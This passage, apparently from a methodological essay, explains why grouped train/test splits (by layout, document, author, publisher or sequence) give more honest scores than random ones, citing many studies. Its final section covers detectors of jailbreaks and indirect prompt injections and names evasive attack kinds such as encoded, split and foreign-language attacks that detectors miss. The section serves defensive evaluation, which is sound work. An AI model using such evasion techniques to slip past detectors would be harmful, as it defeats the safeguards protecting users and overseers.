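The unseen setting trains on two of the three layouts and tests on the third. The 300 test forms measure performance on that layout precisely, but they are a single observation of how a model performs on a new layout, just as one cutoff date is a single observation of a later period. Testing on each layout in turn would show how much the gaps and the ranking depend on which layout is held out.

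### Was the unseen form simply harder?

The test forms differ between the settings, so the fall could also occur because the unseen-template forms have harder layouts. One way to check is to test models that never trained on any of these forms, since training gives them no advantage on one layout over another. Perot, Kang and colleagues (2023) tested eight such systems in *LMDX*. GPT-4V, which received images of the pages, scored 65.3 on the mixed test forms and 69.4 on the unseen-template ones. Gemini Pro, which received the extracted text, scored 69.4 and 73.7. Seven of the eight systems scored 2 to 5 points higher on the unseen-template forms, and the eighth scored about 5 on both.

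The held-out layout was therefore probably a little easier than the mixture, so the gaps in the table understate how much an unfamiliar layout lowers scores. The same seven systems scored within about a point of each other on the single-template and unseen-template test forms, which makes the single-template score a fairer baseline. FormNet lost 15 points from that baseline, and LayoutLMv3 lost 28.

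A larger model with more varied training had a much smaller drop in score on an unseen template. Perot and colleagues turned each page into text, put each line's horizontal and vertical position after it, and fine-tuned the language model PaLM 2-S to return the fields and the positions of the lines they came from. When fine-tuned on 200 registration forms, the model scored 92.8 on mixed templates and 90.2 on the unseen one. With only 10 forms, it scored 87.7 and 86.9.

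Before being trained on the benchmark, the model had already been fine-tuned on other documents, including a diverse set of government forms filled with invented data. None of these overlapped with the benchmark's documents or its lists of fields. The model had therefore been trained on many layouts before the two in the benchmark's training set, and its pre-training text may also have contained public forms. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of this earlier training from the effect of the model's size.

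Perot and colleagues also measured how much the model relied on position by replacing the coordinates with line numbers. On mixed advertising forms with 10 training examples, its score fell from 54.4 to 39.4. Position is legitimate evidence, since a value usually appears near its caption whatever the layout. Holding out layouts lowers a model's score only if it relies on positions specific to its training layouts.

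### Why the advertising forms show almost no gap

On advertising forms, all four of the older models lost less than one point, probably because the forms come in so many layouts. Each layout has so few documents that Wang and colleagues could not run the single-template setting on these forms. A random split therefore already puts many rare layouts into the test set, much as a random split of the Academic dataset holds out most query templates. A model that trains on 200 forms in many layouts also gains little by memorising any one layout, so it has to learn cues that work across layouts. Difficulty doesn't explain the small loss, since the systems without training on the benchmark scored nearly the same on both sets of test forms.

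The choice of score could also have hidden a gap. Lines in the lists of broadcasts outnumber all the other labelled fields by almost two to one, and the models assembled them so poorly that every micro-F1 score in those columns is below 50. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the different field types, so the broadcast lines count for much less. By that measure, the four models scored 86 to 88 on mixed templates and 0.7 to 1.5 points lower on unseen ones, which is a slightly wider gap but still a small one.

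These models could still fail on a new layout that differs more from those they were trained on, and new captions can cause as much trouble as new positions. In one case that Wang and colleagues examined, FormNet found no station name on an advertising form whose layout used the caption "Station", although that station's call sign was common in the training data.

### Repeated layouts in public datasets

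People often use a public dataset's official split without checking whether layouts recur. *Information Redundancy and Biases in Public Document Information Extraction Benchmarks* (Laatiri, Ratnamogan and colleagues, 2023) checked two popular datasets for repeated templates. In SROIE, a collection of about 1,000 scanned receipts, 75% of the test receipts had the same template as a training receipt. In FUNSD, which has 199 scanned forms, 8 of the 50 test forms (16%) had the same template as a training form.

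They identified templates differently in each dataset. For SROIE they grouped receipts by business, which gave groups of 1 to 76. For FUNSD they compared the printed questions on each pair of forms:

overlap(A, B) = (number of questions on both forms) / (number of questions on the longer form).

They treated forms with an overlap of at least 0.7 as the same template, a threshold they chose by comparing the results with groups they had made by hand. They then re-split each dataset so that no template appeared on both sides of a split, and trained 14 models on the old and new splits.

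Every model's F1 on SROIE fell by between 6 and 13 points, and the average fell from about 94 to 86. LiLT, a smaller model that processes text and layout separately, rose from fourth on the official split to first, replacing the large version of LayoutLMv2.

When SROIE's receipts were grouped by business, text-only models lost 9.6 points on average and models that use layout lost 8.0. If memorised positions on the page were the only cause, the layout models should have lost more. The likely reason they didn't is that SROIE asks for the business's name and address, the date and the total, and the name and address are identical on every receipt from the same business. A model can memorise those answers as well as the layout. Grouping by business removes both advantages, so the fall in scores measures more than dependence on layout. Some of the fall could also come from the new test set containing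 different receipts.

On FUNSD, the six text-only models lost 2 to 6 points, but five of the eight models that use layout scored slightly higher on the new split. The models had little to memorise, since no template occurred more than four times and each copy was filled in differently. With about 50 test forms, changes of a point or two may also be due to which forms were in the test set.

### Degrees of familiarity

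*DocILE Benchmark for Document Information Localization and Extraction* (Šimsa, Šulc and colleagues, 2023) describes a test set drawn from 6,680 invoices, orders and similar documents. Its layouts range from ones the model has never seen to ones it has seen hundreds of times. Software first grouped the documents by layout. It compared the horizontal positions of the fields but ignored the vertical ones, because a longer table pushes everything below it down the page. It also compared text that a sender rarely changes, such as its name, payment terms and table headings. People then corrected the groups, producing 1,152 layout clusters, although checking every possible merger would have meant comparing more than half a million pairs.

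Of the 1,000 test documents, a quarter have layouts with no examples available for training, a quarter have layouts with one to three, and half have layouts with four or more. The table gives F1 for RoBERTa, a text-only language model.

| Documents available in the same layout | Single fields | Fields in itemised lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.524 | 0.598 |
| One to three | 0.620 | 0.568 |
| Four or more | 0.742 | 0.756 |

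One to three examples of a layout closed almost half of the gap for single fields but brought no gain for itemised lists. The groups contain different documents, though, and may differ in difficulty. The mix of archives is unlikely to explain the pattern, because Šimsa and colleagues kept the proportions from the two archives similar in all three groups. If the clustering wrongly split a layout, some "new" documents would be familiar, which would shrink the gap.

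Overall, RoBERTa scored 0.664 on single fields. That score depends on the mix of layouts chosen for the test, and few companies will have the same mix. A company that gets 80% of its documents in well-known layouts, and 10% in each of the other groups, could expect roughly 0.71. Reporting a separate score for each group lets a company make this estimate, as with known and new query templates.

### Eleven layouts make a narrow test

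Holding out whole layouts leaves few independent test cases when there are few layouts to begin with. To build the benchmark *FormStruct-Bench*, Ban, Zhu and colleagues (2027) annotated 70 blank forms and had software fill each one in 100 different ways. They assigned 49 of these templates to training, 10 to validation and 11 to testing. The test set therefore has 1,100 pages, but each template accounts for 9.1% of them, so adding or removing one changes the mix of subjects by about that much.

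Subjects ended up very unevenly split between the training and test templates. Government and immigration forms make up 27% of the training templates and business forms 16%, but neither kind appears in the test set. Finance forms rise from 12% of the training templates to 36% of the test templates, and education forms from 8% to 27%. Complexity also differs, with one to eight regions (such as a block of personal details or a signature area) on training pages and four to six on test pages. Ban and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to the subjects and moderate complexity that the test set covers.

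A standard formula for clustered samples gives the number of independent pages that the test set is worth:

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where n is the number of pages, m the number of pages per template and ρ the correlation between the scores of two pages from the same template. With n = 1,100 and m = 100, a correlation of 0.1 leaves the equivalent of about 101 independent pages, and a correlation of 0.5 leaves 22. If all pages from a template stood or fell together, there would be 11. Generating another thousand pages from the same templates would hardly help.

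Ban and colleagues tested multimodal language models from mid-2026 on these pages. One score measures how closely the extracted values match the correct ones, wherever the model puts them. A much stricter score counts a value only if the model reproduces it exactly and puts it in the right field.

| Model | Similarity of values (%) | Exact value in the right field (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 17.2 |
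| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.4 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66.8 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.7 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned on the benchmark | 83.9 | 17.8 |

The models read most of the text on these forms but seldom reproduced both value and field exactly. Unfamiliar layouts may not be the cause, because Ban and colleagues report no scores for pages in familiar layouts. The split makes no difference for the models without fine-tuning, since they trained on none of the benchmark's pages. They may have seen the blank forms in pre-training, because the forms came from an existing dataset and from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The holdout is more informative for Qwen3.5-9B, which was fine-tuned on 49 templates. Fine-tuning raised its value score on 11 other templates by 18 points, so much of what it learned carried over to them.

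### When a brief or a pattern produces the text

An evaluator can compare the visible layouts of filled-in forms. Generated text may have no visible template, but it still has a common origin, which is the unit to hold out. A filled-in form comes from a blank form, and a log line comes from the program statement that prints it. The origin of machine-written text may be a sentence or a set of instructions.

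*KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an attempt to build a classifier that sorts patients' messages in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, by urgency. A program generated 330,000 messages from 165 phrases describing symptoms by adding greetings, times of onset, further context and closing lines. One phrase, meaning "I have a fever and a rash all over my body", yielded 446 messages, all labelled "urgent". Under a random split of messages, a model could recognise the phrase and copy its label, as in the earlier example of passages from one invoice.

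Bayizere therefore held out phrases, but some phrases contain others. If "I have a fever" is in the test set and "I have a fever and a rash" is in the training set, the model has seen every word of the test phrase, but a search for exact duplicates won't find the overlap. Bayizere grouped two phrases whenever one contained the other, or contained all the other's words in the same order, and kept each group on one side of the split.

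Comparing strings was not enough to group the phrases. The fever phrase also has a third-person version, for someone writing about a relative. The two versions begin differently and share 40% of their words, far below the 85% at which the project's near-duplicate check would have flagged them. Only the record of how the phrases were produced showed that both expressed the same complaint. An evaluator who receives generated text without such a record may be unable to rebuild the groups.

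After this grouping, and after setting aside some phrases for choosing when to stop training, Bayizere had 17,942 test messages built from nine phrases. Half of the messages came from one phrase. Bayizere calculated that an adequate test of overall accuracy would need at least 710 distinct phrases, so the project's acceptance check blocked the score from being reported.

Even this split left the greetings and closing lines the same in the training and test messages. The messages also had uniform capitalisation and spacing and no typing errors, so the test messages could not show how a model handles ordinary typing. To test this, Bayizere altered 200 of them. Capitalising the text changed the predicted urgency in 31.5% of cases, and a single typing error changed it in 21%. Bayizere doesn't attribute these changes to the uniform training text, because they could also result from how the model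 splits capitalised words or from its low confidence.

The number of phrases is a suitable measure of the test's size if the generator only rearranges fixed text around them. If the generator changes the syntax or the content, each new message adds some information, so the number of phrases understates the test's size.

Language models vary the wording much more, but their texts can still share a source. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) used language models to write documents for testing library classification. Several models wrote from each brief, which set the subject, genre, topics, audience, style, region and length. In a pilot with 600 briefs and eight models, a random split of documents put versions of 598 briefs on both sides. With eight versions of each brief, such overlap is almost certain by chance. All versions of a brief have the same labels, so this is the label-per-group case, in which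 copying from the training set helps a model most. Assigning whole briefs to one side removed the overlap.

Bommarito didn't measure how much the overlap raises scores. The released collection has 62,899 documents, and the split keeps versions of the same brief on one side for only the 20,367 newer ones. Nobody stored the briefs for the other 42,532, so Bommarito cannot check whether their versions are split across both sides. The main results combine the two parts. Running all the tests on the newer part alone would show whether the older part's split affects the results.

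Holding out briefs also leaves the writing models, the instructions and the list of topics the same on both sides of the split. The documents often contain the name of their subject, because the writers repeat words from the brief. When Bommarito deleted words that gave away the labels, the average score for recognising a document's subject fell by 3.4 points, while deleting the same number of random words barely changed it. On passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of older books, the same deletion lowered the score by 1.2 points.

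Bommarito then trained a simple classifier based on word frequencies. It scored 0.88 on SHELF documents under a grouped split but 0.32 on the Gutenberg passages. The passages are harder to classify in any case, since a classifier trained on other Gutenberg passages reached only 0.51. The remaining difference of 0.19 comes from training on one source of text and testing on another. Holding out briefs could not reveal this difference because every brief passed through the same process. The brief is the right unit to hold out for someone who will classify more documents from that process, but someone who will classify real books needs to hold out the whole process and test on text from another source.

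## What does a document-based holdout test?

A document-based holdout tests how well a model handles documents it has never seen. Passages from one document usually deal with one topic and repeat the same names and technical terms. They have the same author and often the same annotator, who decides doubtful cases in the same way throughout. Many also share a label. For example, most passages in a hostile review are hostile. A random split can put passages from the same document in both the training and test sets, which lets the model learn these shared features in training and use them on the test passages.

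*Consistent yet Contextual* (2026), a study of authors' style, found that authors write most consistently in the middle of their books and least consistently at the beginning and end, where convention has more influence. Training on other passages from the same book therefore probably helps a model more when the test passage comes from the middle than when it comes from the beginning or end.

When developers hold out documents at random, the test documents still come from the same years, authors and publishers as the training documents. Other ways of choosing them can also change the kind of document tested. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes a collection of 294,369 Polish documents from 1800 to 1918, mostly scanned periodicals but also 2,714 transcribed literary works. By default, Kocur's training program would sort the files by name and hold out the last 1% of the text. Because the file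 names begin with the source, this test set would contain every literary work and only 113 of the 291,655 scans. The split would keep each document whole but would mainly test a kind of text missing from the training set. Kocur instead drew 1% of the documents from each source at random.

### Protein relations, split two ways

*Memorization vs. Generalization* (Elangovan, He and Verspoor, 2021) measured the difference on AIMed, a collection of biomedical texts. Each example is a sentence with two proteins marked, and the model decides whether the text describes a relation between them. The researchers replaced the names of the marked proteins with PROTEIN1 and PROTEIN2 and all other protein names with PROTEIN, so a model could not just remember which proteins interact.

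A sentence that mentions k proteins can yield k(k − 1)/2 examples, one for each pair. A sentence with three proteins therefore yields three examples, which are identical except for the digits that mark the pair. In ten-fold cross-validation with random folds, a model tested on one of these examples has trained on at least one of the other two about 99% of the time.

Elangovan and colleagues ran ten-fold cross-validation twice on the same data, once with random folds and once with all examples from the same document kept in one fold. They tested a BiLSTM (which reads a sentence word by word in both directions), a convolutional network, and BioBERT (a language model pre-trained on biomedical text).

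| Model | F1, random folds | F1, whole documents | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 71.7 | 58.7 | 13.0 |
| Convolutional network | 69.9 | 56.1 | 13.8 |
| BioBERT | 77.9 | 64.4 | 13.5 |

However the folds are made, cross-validation tests every example once and trains each model on about nine tenths of the data, so the gap in scores between the two splits can't come from harder test examples or less training data. The models ranked in the same order on both splits. BioBERT's pre-training gave it the best score on each but did not make its gap any smaller.

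The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from near-copies of a single sentence and how much comes from the rest of the document. A third set of folds that keeps near-copies of a sentence together but splits documents across folds would separate the two effects.

### Measuring the overlap

Elangovan and colleagues also measured how closely the test examples resemble the training examples. They removed very common words, counted the remaining words in each example, and compared the counts using cosine similarity. This is 1 when two examples contain the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they have no word in common. For each test example they kept only the similarity to its closest training example, and then averaged:

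overlap = (1/n) × Σ max_j cos(t_i, r_j), summed over i = 1, …, n,

where t_i holds the word counts of test example i and r_j those of training example j. They repeated the calculation with sequences of two and three words.

| AIMed, overlap in per cent | Single words | Two-word sequences | Three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random folds | 97.0 | 82.3 | 73.2 |
| Whole documents | 67.1 | 36.1 | 20.8 |

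The overlap in single words stays fairly high when whole documents are held out, presumably because biomedical texts share a vocabulary. Three-word sequences recur much less often from one document to another.

On four other datasets, the researchers sorted the test examples into bands by their overlap with the training set and scored the language model BERT on each band. Greater overlap often went with a higher score. For finding the names of chemicals in patents, F1 was 85.6 in the band from 25% to 50% and 96.7 in the band above 75%. Three results did not fit the pattern:

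- For finding gene names, F1 rose from 74.5 to 87.1 over the first three bands and then fell to 78.5 in the top one. The top band held only 47 of 5,000 test sentences, and the drop in recall came from six that also appeared word for word in the training set. When the researchers used four groups of equal size instead, F1 rose steadily from 75.4 to 85.9.
- For sorting film reviews into positive and negative, F1 in the four equal groups rose from 92.9 to 94.2 and then fell to 92.8 in the most similar group. Word counts are a poor guide here. "Good movie" and "it's still not a good movie" have an overlap of 100%, because "not" is one of the common words removed.
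- For recognising texts about protein interactions, F1 rose from 56.4 to 63.0 with greater overlap, while accuracy fell from 85.8% to 77.5%.

A change in label frequencies explains the last result, because F1 tends to rise when positive texts are more common. The precision, recall and accuracy in each band imply that positives made up about 11% of the least similar band, 18% of the next and 25% of the third. The share of negative texts that BERT wrongly flagged also rose, from about 14% in the least similar band to 22–23% in the other two. BERT was therefore no better at telling positive from negative texts when they were more similar to its training data.

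### Gaps that depend on the model

The gap on AIMed was nearly the same for all three models, but it can differ between models. *Context in Informational Bias Detection* (2020) tested models that detect when a sentence in a news article slants the reader's view through its choice of facts. When the split kept all sentences about the same news story together instead of dividing sentences at random, RoBERTa's F1 fell from 49.9 to 42.2, and BERT's fell from 38.3 to 37.0. RoBERTa was still better on new stories, but its lead shrank from 11.6 points to 5.2. BERT may have learned too little about individual stories to lose much when tested on new ones.

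The choice of split matters even more in *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a study of methods for detecting false answers from language models. The study uses several questions about each scientist, so questions are grouped by scientist instead of by document. On one subset of the questions, two detectors for the model Llama had almost the same AUC under a random split, 0.917 and 0.904. When the researchers kept all questions about a scientist on the same side of the split, their scores were 0.908 and 0.765. The researchers caution that the grouped scores come from cross-validation and the random ones from a single test set, so the split may not account for the whole difference.

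### Copies with different identifiers

Holding out documents works only if different identifiers really mean different documents. Before splitting the Polish collection, Kocur removed near-duplicates, meaning pairs with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8. Jaccard similarity is the number of five-word sequences that two documents share, divided by the number that occur in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

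Jaccard similarity misses a short document inside a long one. If a pamphlet with 1,000 different sequences was reprinted in a book with 50,000, their similarity is only 0.02, although a model trained on the book has been trained on the pamphlet's full text. The fast search that Kocur used is also approximate, and finds a pair exactly at the threshold only 77% of the time.

Kocur therefore checked the held-out documents again with a different measure, containment:

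containment(T) = |T ∩ R| / |T|,

where T is the set of five-word sequences in a held-out document and R the set of those found anywhere in the training documents. The pamphlet's containment is 1 if the book is in the training set. Of 2,944 held-out documents, 51 had a containment of at least 0.9. Some were newspaper issues that a library had catalogued twice, with a Jaccard similarity of about 0.75, just under the threshold. Others were books that two libraries had each scanned.

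To repair the split, Kocur moved every held-out document with a containment of at least 0.5 into the training set and then measured again, because the moved documents add sequences to the training set that may also occur in documents still held out. The highest containment fell from 0.998 to 0.896 and then to 0.495. Kocur moved 180 documents in total, leaving 2,764 in the test set.

The check still misses editions of the same work that differ in spelling. The literary transcriptions use modern spelling, while the scans keep the original, so two versions of a novel share few five-word sequences. Kocur notes that such pairs may remain on opposite sides of the split and inflate the model's test results.

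Errors in assigning identifiers can have the same effect. In the Kinyarwanda project, where each patient message had to be traced to the phrase that produced it, Bayizere found that the tracing program often failed without warning. When a phrase ended in a full stop, the generator removed it before adding more text, so the program could not find the original phrase in the message and sometimes credited the message to a shorter phrase with the same beginning. At the time, 57 of the project's 100 phrases ended in punctuation, and the fault affected most of the messages.

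### When an example belongs to two documents

In plagiarism detection, each example pairs a suspicious text with a possible source, and the model predicts whether the first reuses the second. Holding out documents is harder here because one document can appear in several pairs.

Suppose a dataset pairs essays 1, 2 and 3 with sources A and B, giving the examples 1–A, 2–A and 3–B. A random split might put 1–A into training and 2–A into the test set, so the model is tested on a source it was trained on. Grouping the pairs by source prevents this. But if essay 2 is also paired with source B, grouping by source can put 2–A into training and 2–B into the test set, so essay 2 appears in both. Grouping by essay instead can separate 1–A from 2–A again.

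To keep training and test documents separate, a developer can treat each document as a point and draw a line between the two documents in each pair. Documents linked by these lines, directly or through other documents, form a connected component, and all pairs in a component must go to the same side of the split. The three original pairs form two components: essays 1 and 2 with source A, and essay 3 with source B. Adding the pair 2–B joins all five documents into one component, which leaves nothing to test on. The developer could restore the split by discarding that pair.

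In *Beyond Representational Similarity*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) used connected components to split 6,791 pairs of scientific documents in 20 different ways. They put about a fifth of the pairs in the test set each time and checked that no document appeared on both sides of any split.

The precaution probably made little difference to the scores in their data. The pairs involve 6,770 suspicious files and 6,768 source files, 13,538 in all. Each pair can reduce the number of separate components by at most one, so at least 13,538 − 6,791 = 6,747 components remain. Therefore, at most 88 of the 6,791 pairs share a document with another pair. If many essays in a collection drew on a few popular sources, the components would be much larger, and splitting pairs at random would leak far more between the training and test sets.

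### Authorship: new texts or new authors?

In authorship attribution, a model assigns a text to one of several candidate authors. Each candidate must appear in the training set, so an evaluator can hold out texts but not authors. In *CHiPS*, Avram and Ţurcaş (2026) split 392 Romanian texts by ten authors this way. They assigned whole texts to training or test before cutting them into shorter passages, and kept all parts of a multi-part work in the same set. A standard classifier based on sequences of two to five characters attributed all 58 held-out texts correctly.

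That is an impressive result for new texts by these authors, but the holdout doesn't show that the classifier recognised their style. Avram and Ţurcaş found that 27 of the 63 held-out files contained their own title, and that one held-out text by Eminescu had a similarity of 0.99 to a training text filed under another title. Masking titles and authors' names did not change the result. However, characters and punctuation can also reflect the genre, the period or the edition's editor, which may be the same in all of an author's texts.

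*The Importance of Suppressing Domain Style in Authorship Analysis* (2020) explains that if one candidate writes romances and another writes thrillers, a model can use genre to tell them apart, which raises its test score. Holding out texts doesn't prevent this, because each author's test texts are in that author's usual genre too. One check is to measure how well a model can identify authors from topic alone. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), which asks language models to identify who wrote scientific papers and other texts, removes names, affiliations, bibliographies and acknowledgements from the papers. For comparison, it also gives the model only keywords or the title and abstract.

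Authorship verification is the task of deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. The task also makes sense for authors who are not in the training data, so evaluators can hold out authors as well as texts. In *Rethinking the Authorship Verification Experimental Setups*, Brad, Manolache and colleagues (2021) split a large collection of fan fiction (amateur stories set in existing fictional worlds) in several ways. The table shows the average of four measures for BERT, O2D2 (the winner of a 2021 competition) and a simple baseline based on the distance between texts.

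| Test texts | BERT | O2D2 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known authors, known fictional worlds | 95.6 | 96.4 | 75.6 |
| New authors, known worlds | 90.2 | 92.6 | 78.6 |
| Known authors, new worlds | 91.6 | 95.1 | 79.9 |
| New authors, new worlds | 88.7 | 67.5 | 75.6 |

Each row uses a different test set, so some of the differences between rows could come from the texts. But the baseline scored the same in the first and last rows, which suggests that the last test set is not inherently harder. BERT scored 7 points lower in the last row than in the first and O2D2 scored 29 points lower, which moved BERT from second place to first. On the last split, O2D2 scored 80.6 on the validation set but 67.5 on the test set, and Brad and colleagues suspect that a calibration step caused this drop.

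BERT relied partly on the names of characters, which are tied more closely to the fictional world than to the author. When Brad and colleagues replaced names with general words such as "person" and trained on a smaller version of the last split, BERT's score rose from 81.7 to 83.1. On posts from an internet forum, a very different kind of text, it rose from 67.0 to 72.6.

### News: when the publisher gives away the label

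A random split of news articles is already a document-based holdout, because each article is a separate document. The test can still be far too easy if the labels depend on the publisher. In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (2021), every model was significantly worse at telling reliable from unreliable news when the test articles came from websites that weren't in the training data.

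They then gave each website a random label and split the articles at random. The labels no longer reflected reliability, so a model could predict them only by recognising the website. RoBERTa's accuracy was only about 2% lower than with the true labels. A high score on the ordinary split is therefore no evidence that the model can judge reliability.

Classifiers of political leaning have the same problem. *Learning Unbiased News Article Representations* (2023) classified 37,554 articles from 389 news sites as left, centre or right. A classifier based on BERT scored 0.749 on a random split and 0.516 on sites it had not seen. The articles from the held-out sites may also be harder to classify. *We Can Detect Your Bias* (2020) avoids this problem by using the same 1,200 test articles, from 12 outlets, with two training sets, only one of which excludes all other articles from those outlets. Any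 difference in score must then come from the training data.

Holding out publishers doesn't always lower the score. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026) tested a small model that uses an article's genre, topic and persuasion techniques as well as its text. The model did about as well on new sources as on a random split, though the two tests used different articles. It did worse when the new sources also had a different political orientation.

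*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) examines a widely used collection in which the real and fake news have no publisher in common. A model trained on such data can learn to recognise the publishers of fake news instead of the signs that a story is fake. Using more data of the same kind or a larger model will not correct the score.

### Patients, speakers and molecules

The same choice of unit arises outside text. A patient may have several scans, each made up of many images, and a speaker may have several recordings. Keeping each scan or recording whole prevents a model from training on one part and being tested on another. But the test set may still include another scan of a patient in the training set, or another recording of the same voice, perhaps made with the same microphone. If the model is meant for new people, developers have to hold out all of each test person's data, as Saeb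 and colleagues did with the phone-sensor recordings.

Molecules don't come in natural groups, so researchers have to define the groups themselves. *Refnd* (2026) predicts how strongly peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, act against microbes. Peptides with similar sequences often have similar effects, and a random split puts similar peptides in both the training and test sets. Under a random split, the correlation between predicted and actual potency was 0.599 for a linear model and 0.664 for a small neural network. When the researchers kept similar sequences on the same side of the split, both models reached only about 0.51, so most of the network's advantage disappeared.

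The result also depends on how well the grouping works. MMseqs2, a program that groups sequences by similarity, separated the peptides better than chance but did not fully enforce the similarity limit the researchers set. Some closely related peptides could therefore still end up on opposite sides of the split.

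## What happens to detectors of prompt attacks when whole sources or attack types are held out?

A detector of prompt attacks reads text before it reaches a language model and flags anything meant to make the model disobey its instructions. Some attacks are jailbreaks, in which users try to get around the model's safety training. Others are indirect prompt injections, which sit in an email or web page that the model processes for a user. Detectors often score close to 100% on a random split but much lower on sources or types of attack missing from their training data.

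Developers usually train these detectors on a pool of public datasets that differ in phrasing, format and share of attacks. Some contain only attacks, while others, such as an archive of office emails, contain none. A classifier can often get the label right by recognising which dataset an example came from. A random split doesn't reveal this, because it puts examples from every dataset in both the training and test sets.

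### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation is a group split in which each dataset is a group. The evaluator trains a classifier on all datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied this method to 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin merged two datasets that shared a set-up, which left 17 to hold out. Six contained only attacks, five contained only harmless text, and six contained both.

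Fomin ran each prompt through a language model and recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) at the end of the user's message. He then trained a logistic regression on these activations to tell attacks from harmless text. The table gives the AUC over the pooled predictions for all datasets.

| Language model | Five-fold random cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out | Reported gap, in points |
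|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The rounded scores in the last row imply a gap of 16.9.) The four models scored about equally well in cross-validation but differed by 9 points on unfamiliar datasets. A lack of training data can't explain the lower scores, because holding out even the largest dataset leaves about 86% of the prompts for training, compared with 80% in five-fold cross-validation.

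Pooling the predictions may explain part of the gap. When each dataset is held out in turn, a different classifier scores each one, and a score of 0.6 from one classifier may mean the same as 0.8 from another. Pooled AUC compares all the scores on one scale, so it can be low even if each classifier ranks its own test prompts well.

However, accuracy also fell on individual datasets. For the six datasets with an official test set, Llama's accuracy was 1.2 to 25.4 points lower when the dataset was missing from training, although the two accuracies were measured on different samples of each dataset. The gap also appeared on datasets with both malicious and benign prompts. Its weighted average was 12.5 points on five such datasets, after Fomin excluded one that was 95% malicious.

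Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, include this test in the checks for every release of their company's detector, along with cross-validation that keeps near-duplicate prompts in the same fold. However, their headline F1 of 97.4% still comes from random folds.

### Features that depend on one dataset

To see what the classifier relied on, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any one prompt. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a single concept. Fomin trained a classifier on these features, then retrained it with each dataset left out in turn, and calculated how much of its weight each feature kept:

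r_j = the smallest value of w_j^(−i) / w_j over all datasets i,

where w_j is the weight of feature j when the classifier trains on everything and w_j^(−i) its weight without dataset i. If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 to 0.3 when one dataset is missing, its retention is 0.15, even if leaving out any other dataset makes no difference.

Fomin counted features with a retention of 0.5 or less as shortcuts. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts for Llama (28%) and 22 for Gemma (44%). The share falls to as little as 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and rises to as much as 56% with a cutoff of 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were much more active on attacks than on harmless text, so comparing how often each feature appears in the two classes would have missed them.

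A feature with low retention isn't necessarily spurious. Six of Llama's shortcuts depended on a dataset of attempts to extract a password, which supplied nearly all the attacks of that kind. A feature that correctly recognised such attempts would also lose its weight without that dataset. But every prompt in the dataset came with the same instructions about a secret password, so a feature that recognised only those instructions would be just as useful in training.

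A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy from the autoencoder's features and 89.1% from the activations directly. This shows that the information is available, but not that the attack detector uses it. The detector's weights provide stronger evidence that it does. The 16 directions in activation space that best distinguished the datasets contained 9.2% of the length of the detector's weight vector, compared with 0.4% for 16 random directions.

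When Fomin removed those 16 directions, accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points overall. It rose by 21 points on one set of email attacks and fell by 34 on a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools. Removing random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify a dataset therefore also seem to carry information about attacks. This would explain why standard remedies failed, since they try to make a classifier ignore the source of an example and would remove that information too.

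Fomin tried seven remedies, including penalising the classifier when a second network could guess the dataset, and giving small datasets more weight. They changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Fomin didn't tune them exhaustively, so better settings may exist. Deleting Llama's 14 shortcut features changed the pooled AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

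### Holding out types of attack

Holding out one dataset often leaves similar attacks in the training data. When Fomin held out whole categories instead, pooled AUC fell by another 2.8 points. Most of the change on attacks came from plain harmful requests, where accuracy fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. The two datasets of these requests closely resemble each other, so training on one had helped with the other. Accuracy on jailbreaks and indirect injections fell by only about a point.

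*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) tested a detector on held-out attack types, using 5,441 artificial prompts. Most of the prompts consist of a task, a short document and an inserted instruction, which may be malicious or harmless. Akhi trained DeBERTa-v3, a small language model, without three types of attack: attacks disguised by an encoding, split into pieces, or written in other languages. The model was 75.5% accurate on a test set containing these types, compared with 100% on a random tenth of the training pool.

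The two test sets contain different prompts, and always answering "malicious" would score 66.0% on the harder one. The harder set also uses new documents and new wording throughout. The new wording doesn't explain the missed attacks, because in a repeated set of runs the model caught every attack of a familiar type and missed only attacks of held-out types. It caught 18% of the encoded attacks and 88% of the split ones, so the result depends heavily on which types an evaluator holds out.

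In the random split, 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. Akhi suggests that this overlap may have contributed to the perfect score. But most prompts open with one of 12 standard tasks, which occur with both malicious and harmless instructions, so a shared opening often doesn't help predict the label. Repeated attack phrases later in the prompt may have helped the model more, as with the text-generating patterns discussed earlier.

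Adding 24 encoded and split attacks to the training data raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test of those two types and harmless prompts. Adding more examples of attack types already in the training data did not consistently raise accuracy, and neither did using a larger model. The improvement from the 24 examples carried over to attacks built from templates they hadn't used.

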